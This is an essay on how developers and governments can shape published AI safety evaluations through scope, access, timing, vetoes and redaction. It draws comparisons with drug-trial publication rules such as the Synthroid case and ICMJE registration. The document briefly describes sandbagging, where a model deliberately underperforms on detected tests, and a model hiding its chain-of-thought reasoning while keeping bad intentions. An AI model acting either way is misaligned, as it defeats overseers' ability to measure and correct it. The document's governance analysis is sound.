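# Keeping AI safety evaluations free from editing by sponsors and governments

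## How a sponsor or government can change an evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI system for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice break into a computer network, or for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. The companies that build the most capable systems run many evaluations themselves. In recent years they have also let outsiders evaluate their systems, partly because few people trust a company's own claims that its product is safe. The outsiders write a report, and the company under evaluation often decides how much of it the public can read. When the evaluator is part of a government, a minister or the head of an agency can make that decision.

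The *developer* is the company that builds the system. The *evaluator* tests the system or reviews the developer's safety claims, and a *third-party* evaluator is one that is not part of the company. The *sponsor* is whoever commissions the work, pays for it or grants the access it needs. In AI, the sponsor is often the developer. A *finding* is a conclusion the evaluator draws from evidence, such as a test score or a log file. The evidence is not a finding, and neither is advice about what anyone should do next.

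*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation running it, from verification, which confirms a specific claim. It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance, and concludes that auditing of leading AI companies, in the paper's full sense of the term, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three jobs for an outsider: confirming the developer's work by repeating or reviewing it, testing the system with the outsider's own methods, and supplying expertise or labour that the developer lacks. An evaluator who only reviews the developer's work works from evidence that the developer produced.

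Four evaluators matter most here. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. It runs mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government's technology department, is among METR's funders. UK AISI's rough American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department. Both government bodies have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers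 then fixed.

### From contract to release

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test whether a new safeguard stops its model from helping with cyberattacks. The evaluator gives the model 20 attack tasks with the safeguard switched on. The draft report contains the sentence "the model completed 14 of 20 attack tasks, so the safeguard is inadequate." A sponsor or government could have kept that sentence out of the draft in many ways, and could still have it changed or removed.

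A sponsor can first influence an evaluation through the contract, which sets the scope. Had the developer limited the work to requests from ordinary customers, the evaluator would never have run the attack tasks, and the report would have been accurate and favourable. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets an organisation meet a commitment in form but not in substance, and they want evaluators to be free to widen the inquiry as they find problems. The Frontier Model Forum instead leaves the choice to developers, who engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is a reasonable engineering criterion, but it lets the party with most to lose from a bad result decide the timing and depth of testing.

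Access affects what an evaluator can find within the scope. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Someone who can only type prompts and read answers may miss an ability that appears once engineers remove the model's refusals. An evaluator may also overestimate a risk if it doesn't know about a second layer of monitoring that would have caught the attack. Deeper access reduces both errors, but the evaluator still depends on the developer to provide it. In a 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR used three kinds of non-public evidence, all supplied by Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access,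 notes or records could undermine the independence of the assessment.

Timing can also weaken an evaluation, and it is harder to object to because nobody has refused anything. A developer can give evaluators access only a week before launch, or let them test an early version of the model and then release a later one. Companies change their systems so often that, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Delaying publication therefore makes a report less useful even if the sponsor doesn't change a word. If a sponsor holds a finished report for three months, customers may be using a different model by the time it is published, and the developer can truthfully reply that the finding concerns an old one.

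The developer usually reads a draft before the public does. This *publication review* can lead to rewording, which alters sentences, or redaction, which removes specific information from the public version. Some contracts add a *veto*, the power to stop publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could both veto and redact the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. Even so, an evaluator who knows about a veto may write differently, and readers cannot measure by how much. A developer's option to withdraw can have much the same effect as a veto while drawing less attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, let each participant withdraw silently before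 approving the use of its private information.

After release, a developer can quote an evaluation selectively. Many readers see outside evaluators' results only in a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a new model and how it was tested. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, often omit details of method, and sometimes don't name the evaluators. In the invented case, the developer could write that an independent evaluator "observed the safeguard stopping cyberattacks", which is true of six tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, as one remedy, that the evaluator attest that any summary the company publishes is fair.

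Governments can intervene at all of these points, though their tools differ from a sponsor's. A minister can narrow a government institute's work by changing its mandate or cutting its budget, without needing a contract clause. A department that requires clearance before its staff publish has something close to the power to both review and veto their work. White House officials used that power to reword US climate reports in the early 2000s. Governments can also restrict what outside evaluators publish, for example by classifying results that bear on weapons.

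An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid some disputes, even if nobody edits its report. The best evidence that this happens comes from METR, an evaluator, which wrote that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced both the design of its 2026 pilot and smaller judgement calls. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editorial practice. The admission is still credible because it goes against METR's own interest. METR takes no money from companies, so dependence on access seems to be enough to produce some restraint without payment. Nobody has measured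 how much restraint there is across the field.

### Four edits to one sentence

Return to the draft sentence and suppose that it goes through publication review. Here are four things that could come out.

| Edit | Published text |
|---|---|
| Factual correction | "The model completed 12 of 18 valid attack tasks, so the safeguard is inadequate." |
| Redaction for security | "The model completed 14 of 20 attack tasks [task descriptions and successful method removed], so the safeguard is inadequate." |
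| Softened conclusion | "The model completed 14 of 20 attack tasks, so there is room to strengthen the safeguard." |
| Omission | Nothing. The report moves on to the next result: "the model refused 48 of 50 direct requests for attack code." |

The evaluator makes the correction because the developer shows from its logs that the safeguard had failed to load in two of the successful runs. Dropping those runs lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%, and the finding stands. If the logs had shown the same fault in eleven of the fourteen successful runs, 3 successes in 9 valid tasks would remain, and the evaluator might well withdraw the word "inadequate". That change would make the report more accurate. A finding can therefore change without abuse, provided that new evidence justifies the change and the evaluator makes it.

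The security redaction doesn't change the finding, but it makes the finding harder to check. Without the task descriptions, outside readers can't tell whether the 20 tasks resembled real attacks. A more extensive redaction could also remove "14 of 20", leaving the wording of the finding intact but none of the supporting evidence visible. People in the field call information *material* when it could change a reader's view of the conclusion, and redactions can remove much of the material evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know this because METR published a *redaction statement*, a note on whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on what was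 removed.

Softening changes the finding but leaves every number correct. An attentive reader might notice that 14 out of 20 conflicts with "room to strengthen", but only if they know what score would have counted as a failure. "Inadequate" implies a standard that the sentence does not state. If the evaluator had written down in advance that more than five successes meant failure, the softened version would plainly contradict the protocol. Otherwise, the developer can argue, perhaps in good faith, that the dispute is about tone. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which evaluators fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results. They recommend it to protect against evaluator bias, but it would also make this kind of edit much easier to catch.

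Omission does the most damage here. Everything left in the report is true, the remaining result looks reassuring (48 refusals out of 50), and nothing shows that another result was removed. The public therefore gets a different finding from the one the evaluator still holds.

Softening and omission change the published finding without any new evidence. Correction may change it legitimately, and redaction keeps the finding's wording but weakens the published support for it. Real edits will be harder to classify. For example, a developer can propose a softer phrase as a "clarification", and an evaluator may accept it because the first draft was too strong.

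### Why some review before release is legitimate

Developers should still be able to review drafts before publication, because evaluators make mistakes and the developer often holds the logs that would show them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have defined chances to correct factual errors, add context and respond to preliminary conclusions. Unlike in quiet lobbying, the company's objections would be on record, so readers could see how the evaluator dealt with them.

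Some details would also help attackers. In the invented case, a full account of the 14 successful attempts would show readers how to get past the safeguard, and the developer may need weeks to repair it. UK AISI describes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* as a case for maximum transparency that still provides for withholding sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. Besides preventing misuse, withholding material can prevent data contamination, in which publicly circulated test questions end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then mean little. The Canadian piece also explains that readers need to know an evaluation's purpose and the kind of use it represents, because a result for typical users may not hold for malicious ones.

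Trade secrets are the most contestable ground for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. A developer that expected all of this to be published would presumably show evaluators less of it, and the public would get complete reports that covered very little. But commercial sensitivity can be interpreted broadly, and the company claiming it may also be the one that the information would embarrass. Many redactions are probably mundane. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed those in METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 model: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions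 or the tone. Readers have to take that on trust, though the assurance comes from the evaluator rather than the developer.

Full openness is therefore one defensible rule among several, and people who accept everything above still disagree about who should control the text. Four views have serious support:

- Evaluators should have the final word on what they publish, with developers free to comment but not to decide.
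- Developers may remove confidential or dangerous details, provided that the public learns of the removal and of whether the conclusions depend on what is missing.
- Governments should approve the text, in the strictest version sentence by sentence, as they do for the summaries of the United Nations climate panel, so that they cannot easily disown it later.
- Neither the company under evaluation nor a political superior should choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator, because rules about the text do little for an evaluator who fears losing the work.

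## The case for giving evaluators the final word on publication

Supporters of giving evaluators the final word would let a developer comment on a draft report, and perhaps delay its publication briefly to fix a weakness it describes. The evaluator would then publish whether or not the developer agreed.

Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) comes close to this view. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Her starting point is that little is known about the risk of humans losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and she thinks companies' public safety claims are too imprecise to verify or refute. She therefore argues that outside evaluators should put less effort into certifying those claims and more into producing evidence, and should publish as much of it as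 they can, a norm she calls "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could make the hard scientific judgments themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, developers would learn from one another. Competitors can't easily share detailed information in private, so their researchers already read each other's system cards and risk reports, but these rarely contain enough practical detail to help much. Second, scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Third, outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. Published evidence and methods would let other scientists recognise competent evaluators and would make it harder for a developer to get away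 with choosing a friendly one.

Being able to check evaluators matters most here, because otherwise nobody would supervise how they use the final word. But Cotra doesn't claim that they can publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She gives limited capacity and companies' intellectual property as general reasons why reports will fall short of full disclosure. Someone could accept her whole argument and still let a developer remove a trade secret. Her argument supports giving evaluators the final word once we consider who decides what is too sensitive to publish. A developer with that power can remove embarrassing evidence, which may be what outsiders most need to judge the evaluator's work.

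Sponsor control can also make the analysis worse before any reader sees it. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra describes the work behind METR's pilot assessment of four developers. METR had to justify in advance why each item it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk, which left no room to discover problems that nobody had thought of. Because companies could redact at their discretion, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence for months. When more people could discuss it, they raised new considerations and framings. This is one participant's account, but a redaction statement would not reveal the harm it describes.

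### How a veto stopped a drug study

Medicine has much longer experience than AI with companies paying outsiders to test their products. The case of Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), shows what can happen when a contract lets a sponsor veto publication. Rennie described the case in *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the American medical journal *JAMA*, where he was a deputy editor. He had a stake in the case, because the veto had kept *JAMA* from publishing a paper it had already accepted.

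Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its manufacturer's claims that other versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, asked Dong to compare Synthroid with three competitors, and both expected Synthroid to prove better. Under the contract Dong signed in May 1988, the data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Dong assumed the clause was routine. The university's rules forbade it, but until 1993 the university had no general requirement for central review of such contracts.

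Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of the four products for six weeks, in random order, without the main investigators knowing who was taking which. By the end of 1990 it was clear that all four products were equivalent. The team calculated that switching away from Synthroid might save $356 million a year.

Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. According to Rennie, it listed scores of supposed deficiencies, including failures to carry out procedures that the protocol had never called for. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Dong's team made many changes to accommodate the company and in April 1994 sent the paper to *JAMA*, which accepted it after review by five experts. Dong withdrew the paper twelve days before it was due to appear on 25 January 1995.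 A university lawyer had told her that, because of the clause, UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

The chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business that March for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Company employees then published their own reanalysis of the team's data without acknowledging the people who had done the study. It reached the opposite conclusion and appeared in a journal where one of the employees was an associate editor. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996, and in November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, noting that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. It took this outside pressure for Knoll to agree not to block the paper, which *JAMA* published unchanged in April 1997. The Daily Bruin (1997) reported that Knoll reached a tentative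 settlement with a coalition of plaintiffs that August.

The company's president said he had "stopped a flawed study" that would have put patients at risk. Rennie conceded that the study was imperfect because, although average levels of a key hormone were similar across the products, individual patients' levels differed, which could matter to someone switching brands. In the same issue, *JAMA* printed a letter from Knoll objecting to the conclusions, along with the researchers' reply. A sponsor that believes a study is wrong can respond this way without controlling the study.

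The veto caused less than half of the delay. About 40 months passed between the end of the study and its submission to *JAMA*, while Boots raised objections under no deadline. The veto then held up the accepted paper for another 27 months. Banning vetoes would not have shortened the first delay, which is why the rules that medicine adopted also limit the time for comments.

### What the medical journals require

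In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, issued *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not review or publish articles from studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The statement allows a sponsor to review a manuscript for a defined period, for example 30 to 60 days, to file for patents, but the sponsor "must impose no impediment, direct or indirect" to publishing the full results. The editors warned that government sponsors could censor research too, especially when results appear to contradict current policy.

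The current rules keep the same principle. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all the data, or with their freedom to analyse it and publish "when and where they choose". Journals may ask to see the agreement in confidence, and the article must disclose any restrictions on submitting it for publication. In January 2026 ICMJE revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and added a section on access to data. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* says that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that a sponsored study's contract should expressly allow this. When academics work with company staff, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. Without such a rule, researchers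 might be free to publish conclusions they could not check.

A fixed comment period is simple to run. Suppose the contract follows the University of California's rule, which Rennie gives as 30 days for comments and at most another 60 if the sponsor wants to file a patent. The researchers send their draft on 1 March. The sponsor has until 31 March to report errors, supply missing context or identify something it wants to patent. The researchers decide which comments to accept, and they can submit the paper on 1 April even if the sponsor still objects, unless it wants to file a patent. In that case, they wait until 30 May at the latest. Springer Healthcare quotes publication guidance that recommends at most 30 days for sponsor review.

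Comment periods protect only papers that somebody has written. A sponsor could still leave a disappointing trial in a drawer, or report a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. Registration deals with both, and it works like this under ICMJE's rules:

1. Before or when the first patient consents to take part, the researchers submit 24 items of information about the trial, including its main outcome, to an approved public registry. Approval from an ethics committee is no substitute.
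2. The registry gives the trial a number and shows the public that it exists. ICMJE rejects entries with missing or uninformative fields, and entries that stay hidden in a "lock box".
3. The researchers run the trial, and journals print its number with the article. Anyone can then compare the registered plan with the published results.
4. If the researchers registered late, a journal can make an exception, but these should be rare. The article must say when and why registration was late, and the editors should publish their reason for allowing it.

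Registration has been a condition of publication in ICMJE journals for clinical trials that began after 1 July 2005, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, so some funders and governments add a deadline for results. Citeline (2026) reports that two Australian public funders require results from the trials they pay for to be shared within 12 months of primary completion.

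### The evidence from drug trials

Clauses like the one in the Dong case were not unusual, though the case itself was extreme. Rennie cites a study of American university–industry research centres in which 35% of signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let it delay them. The best look inside the contracts comes from *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, for which Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in and around Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack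 on academics*, points out that none of the published articles mentioned the sponsor's ownership of the data or right of approval.

These figures measure sponsors' power to suppress results, not how often they used it. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post on the study, explains that the sample contained only trials that had led to publication, so it excluded any trial that a sponsor had kept from being published. Gøtzsche and colleagues also read 44 protocols from 2004, three years after the editors had said they would refuse such studies, and found similar constraints. Three years is not long, and the protocols came from one city, but the editors' statement does not seem to have changed what sponsors put in their contracts.

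To measure how much is missing from the published record, researchers need a complete list of trials, which the FDA has. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, fix the methods in advance, and submit the raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

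| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA judged 51% of the full set of trials positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by 32%. In the 11 trials published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so, the articles presented a different, favourable result as the main outcome, and nine of them left out the disappointing main result.

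Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were missing because companies and authors had not submitted them or because journals had rejected them. Giving researchers the final word on publication would have helped only to the extent that sponsors were responsible.

The follow-up study offers better evidence that rules can help. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, applied the same method to 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Since the earlier trials, journals had begun to require registration, and a 2007 US law had required companies to report trial results. The share of non-positive trials published in line with the FDA's view rose from 11% to 47% (7 of 15), and the inflation of the benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The sample is small, and other things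 changed over those years. The list of trials gives no public registry number for any of the five it marks as "not published". This is suggestive, because the journals' rule was meant to expose such trials, but these five may have begun before the rule.

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In its latest version, from 2017, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

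Standard checks for bias did not explain the gap, since sponsored studies looked no worse on them and did better at keeping participants or researchers unaware of who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which is what softened wording would produce. A right to publish could help with that, but not with a sponsor that asks only flattering questions or hires only agreeable researchers. Separating evaluators from those who pay and appoint them would address those problems more directly.

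These studies support registration and compulsory reporting more strongly than a ban on vetoes alone. The 2001 statement had little visible effect on Danish contracts by 2004, while reporting improved after outsiders could see which trials existed. The two rules also depend on each other, since an evaluator bound by a veto may register a study but be unable to report it.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

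A full AI evaluation can help attackers, whereas a published drug trial rarely helps anyone do harm. A narrow exception, modelled on the one for late registration, would address this risk by letting the evaluator withhold the dangerous detail, provided it says that it has done so and why, and publishes the rest. In the invented cyberattack case, the evaluator would make the security redaction itself. Attackers could learn from the remaining score that the safeguard is weak, but not how to beat it.

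An evaluator with the final word could misjudge what is dangerous, and the developer often knows its own safeguards better. Publishing too much is also harder to undo than waiting. These concerns are a good reason to give the developer time to warn the evaluator of dangers and fix any weakness the evaluation found. They are a weaker reason to let the developer decide what is published, particularly when it comes to findings, which seldom contain anything an attacker could use.

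The medical model works less well for trade secrets. A 60-day delay can satisfy both medical researchers and their sponsor, because the sponsor no longer needs secrecy once it has filed its patent. AI developers protect much of what they know by keeping it secret, and a delay doesn't make a training method safe to reveal to competitors. Cotra acknowledges that complete openness about research would essentially wipe out companies' very valuable intellectual property. Evaluators can avoid some of these conflicts by leaving out technical details that their conclusions don't depend on. When a conclusion does depend on a secret, supporters of giving evaluators the final word have to accept either some redaction agreed in advance or a developer that never shares the secret.

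The most serious difficulty is that a developer can refuse access. Drug companies need trials to get a product approved, and they want the results in journals that doctors trust, so editors could put pressure on them by refusing to publish. A developer, by contrast, can usually release a model without an outside evaluator's report, and it can describe its own tests in a system card. An evaluator who insists on the final word may lose the work. In 2001 ICMJE described medical researchers in the same position, accepting "draconian" terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. The editors responded by acting together, so that a researcher who accepted such terms could no longer offer a sponsor publication in their journals.

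The leading AI evaluators could adopt a common rule against vetoes over publication, but developers could still hire a less demanding competitor or go without an evaluation. The rule would have more force if regulators, insurers or large customers gave no credit to a report that the developer could have stopped. Until someone with that kind of leverage does this, evaluators will depend largely on developers volunteering to give them the final word.

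Registration requires less of developers and may be easier to get. When a developer agrees to an evaluation, the evaluator could publish an entry listing the model, the scope, the kind of access, the developer's powers over the text and the date the report is due. For a scored test, the entry would also state what counts as failure. In METR's pilot, companies could withdraw silently. With a registry, a withdrawal would leave an entry with no report, and readers could ask why. Over time, researchers could count how many evaluations went unpublished, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressant trials. They can't do that for AI now because no organization holds a complete list of evaluations.

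The medical rules would need some changes. Part of an entry would have to stay sealed to prevent data contamination, even though ICMJE doesn't accept hidden registrations. Evaluators can't fix all their questions in advance for the open-ended investigations Cotra wants, so those entries could record only the subject, the access and the deadline, much as ICMJE encourages registration of observational research without requiring it. 30 days is a long time to hold a report about a model that may change within weeks. A week might be enough for ordinary comments, with a longer wait only for details of a weakness that the developer is still repairing.

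## The case for letting developers redact, with public notice

AI developers and evaluators are moving towards an agreement that gives neither side full control of the published report. The developer gives the evaluator access to its systems, documents and staff, and in return it may remove certain information from the report. The evaluator can still tell readers that information was removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

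People who favour letting developers redact, with public notice, can accept most of the argument from medicine against vetoes. But they expect that a developer that can't redact trade secrets will withhold its internal evidence from the evaluator.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what internal evidence can add. Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers search it for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide the reasoning but keep the intentions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought of its model Claude Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An outsider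 typing prompts into the public product would have been unlikely to discover this. Although Anthropic's written answers stayed confidential, METR publicly cited the pressure as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

### How the contract terms changed

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but METR had no formal arrangements or commitments on access.

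Later contracts were formal and favoured the developer. OpenAI printed excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI's "review and approval in writing", which amounts to a veto. The excerpts set no deadline for approval. The outputs of any model version that was not public on the proposed publication date were confidential, and so was the tester's own work based on them.

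In the invented cyberattack case, that definition would cover the finding if the evaluator got its 14 successes out of 20 from a pre-release version and the developer then launched a modified one. The score would remain confidential because the public never received the version that produced it. One excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it would have needed permission even to tell readers about the approval clause. Another excerpt ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these terms, since readers could finally see what testers had agreed to.

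METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report also went through publication review, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information but would not approve conclusions about risk. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review as it stood. The result was good, but it depended on that informal understanding. The report from METR's early-2026 pilot with four developers included a redaction statement, and METR said so at the top of its summary.

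On 14 October 2026 METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, links to that statement when it sets out METR's rights to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review. METR still published a conclusion that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

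On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's review of another part of the same risk report, published on 20 October, still disclosed a veto, perhaps because the work had begun under an older agreement.

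OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September.

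| Arrangement | Veto | Grounds for redaction | Delay | Right to disclose redactions | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, through written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | No deadline for approval | None in the excerpts | Early models, some without safeguards; reasoning traces for some testers |
| METR's pilot review of Anthropic, October 2025 | — | Leaks of confidential information, by informal understanding | — | METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing | Internal documents, written answers, interviews |
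| METR's approach, as applied in November 2026 | — | Any non-public information | — | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Private risk report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, October 2026 | No | Predefined categories, applied by Anthropic | — | — | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Assessors publish independently | Confidential information | OpenAI may request it | — | Within an agreed scope |

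A dash means that the term is unclear, not that the developer lacks the power.

Within a year, both companies gave up the right to approve the whole text, at least for the evaluators closest to them. The grounds for redaction narrowed much less. Almost all of an embedded evaluator's most useful evidence is non-public, so a developer that can remove "any non-public information" could remove everything from a report except its conclusions. The terms on delaying publication are the least settled, which is worrying because Boots delayed Betty Dong's study for longer by raising objections than by using its veto.

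### Why developers want the power to redact

OpenAI mainly argues that confidentiality lets it share more with testers. It gave some testers its models' chain of thought, which let them identify cases of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. Testers in biology and cybersecurity also received versions with fewer safeguards, and some experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. Transcripts from such a model could be dangerous, so OpenAI has a reason to review what testers publish.

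OpenAI also reviews publications for factual accuracy, but checking accuracy justifies less control than the company took in 2025. A developer can comment on a draft or publish a reply, as Knoll did, without having a right of approval.

Some useful assessments consist entirely of reviewing private material. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a developer's own work as one of the jobs for outsiders, and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, shows why. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing test records and details of its retraining method with outside reviewers. It changed the method in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and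 why it had rejected the rest. A rule allowing reviewers to publish whatever they saw would have allowed them to publish instructions for making the model dangerous.

Anthropic says the purpose of deep access is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. If that is the aim, the approach requires some secrecy, because the public can't have the same access. Readers get the judgement of someone who has seen the evidence, and they can learn from the redaction statement how far they have to rely on that judgement.

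### Four tests for a redaction

METR's 2025 work involved two documents, and Anthropic had a say over what appeared in both. It redacted its own risk report, and it separately checked METR's review for leaks. The four tests apply to the risk report. METR had the full text alongside the planned public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts without revealing what they covered. METR assessed them on these points:

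1. Scope: what kind of information is missing, and how much of it?
2. Justification: does the evaluator agree with the developer's public reasons for removing it?
3. Balance: is the cut a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does the missing information bear on any substantive disagreement between the evaluator and the developer?

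In one redaction, Anthropic took an estimate of the growth in *effective compute* out of the public report. The estimate was part of the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If a company triples the computation it uses and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. Modest growth makes a large hidden jump in ability less likely.

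The cuts were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR valued the marks because readers could then trust that the rest of the text was intact. It also accepted the justification that the information was commercially sensitive, because details of how Anthropic developed its models would plausibly help competitors.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and the final version told readers that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the scale-up with METR. METR then judged it appropriate to withhold the estimate itself. It reported that only this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, among the redacted contents, were material to its assessment.

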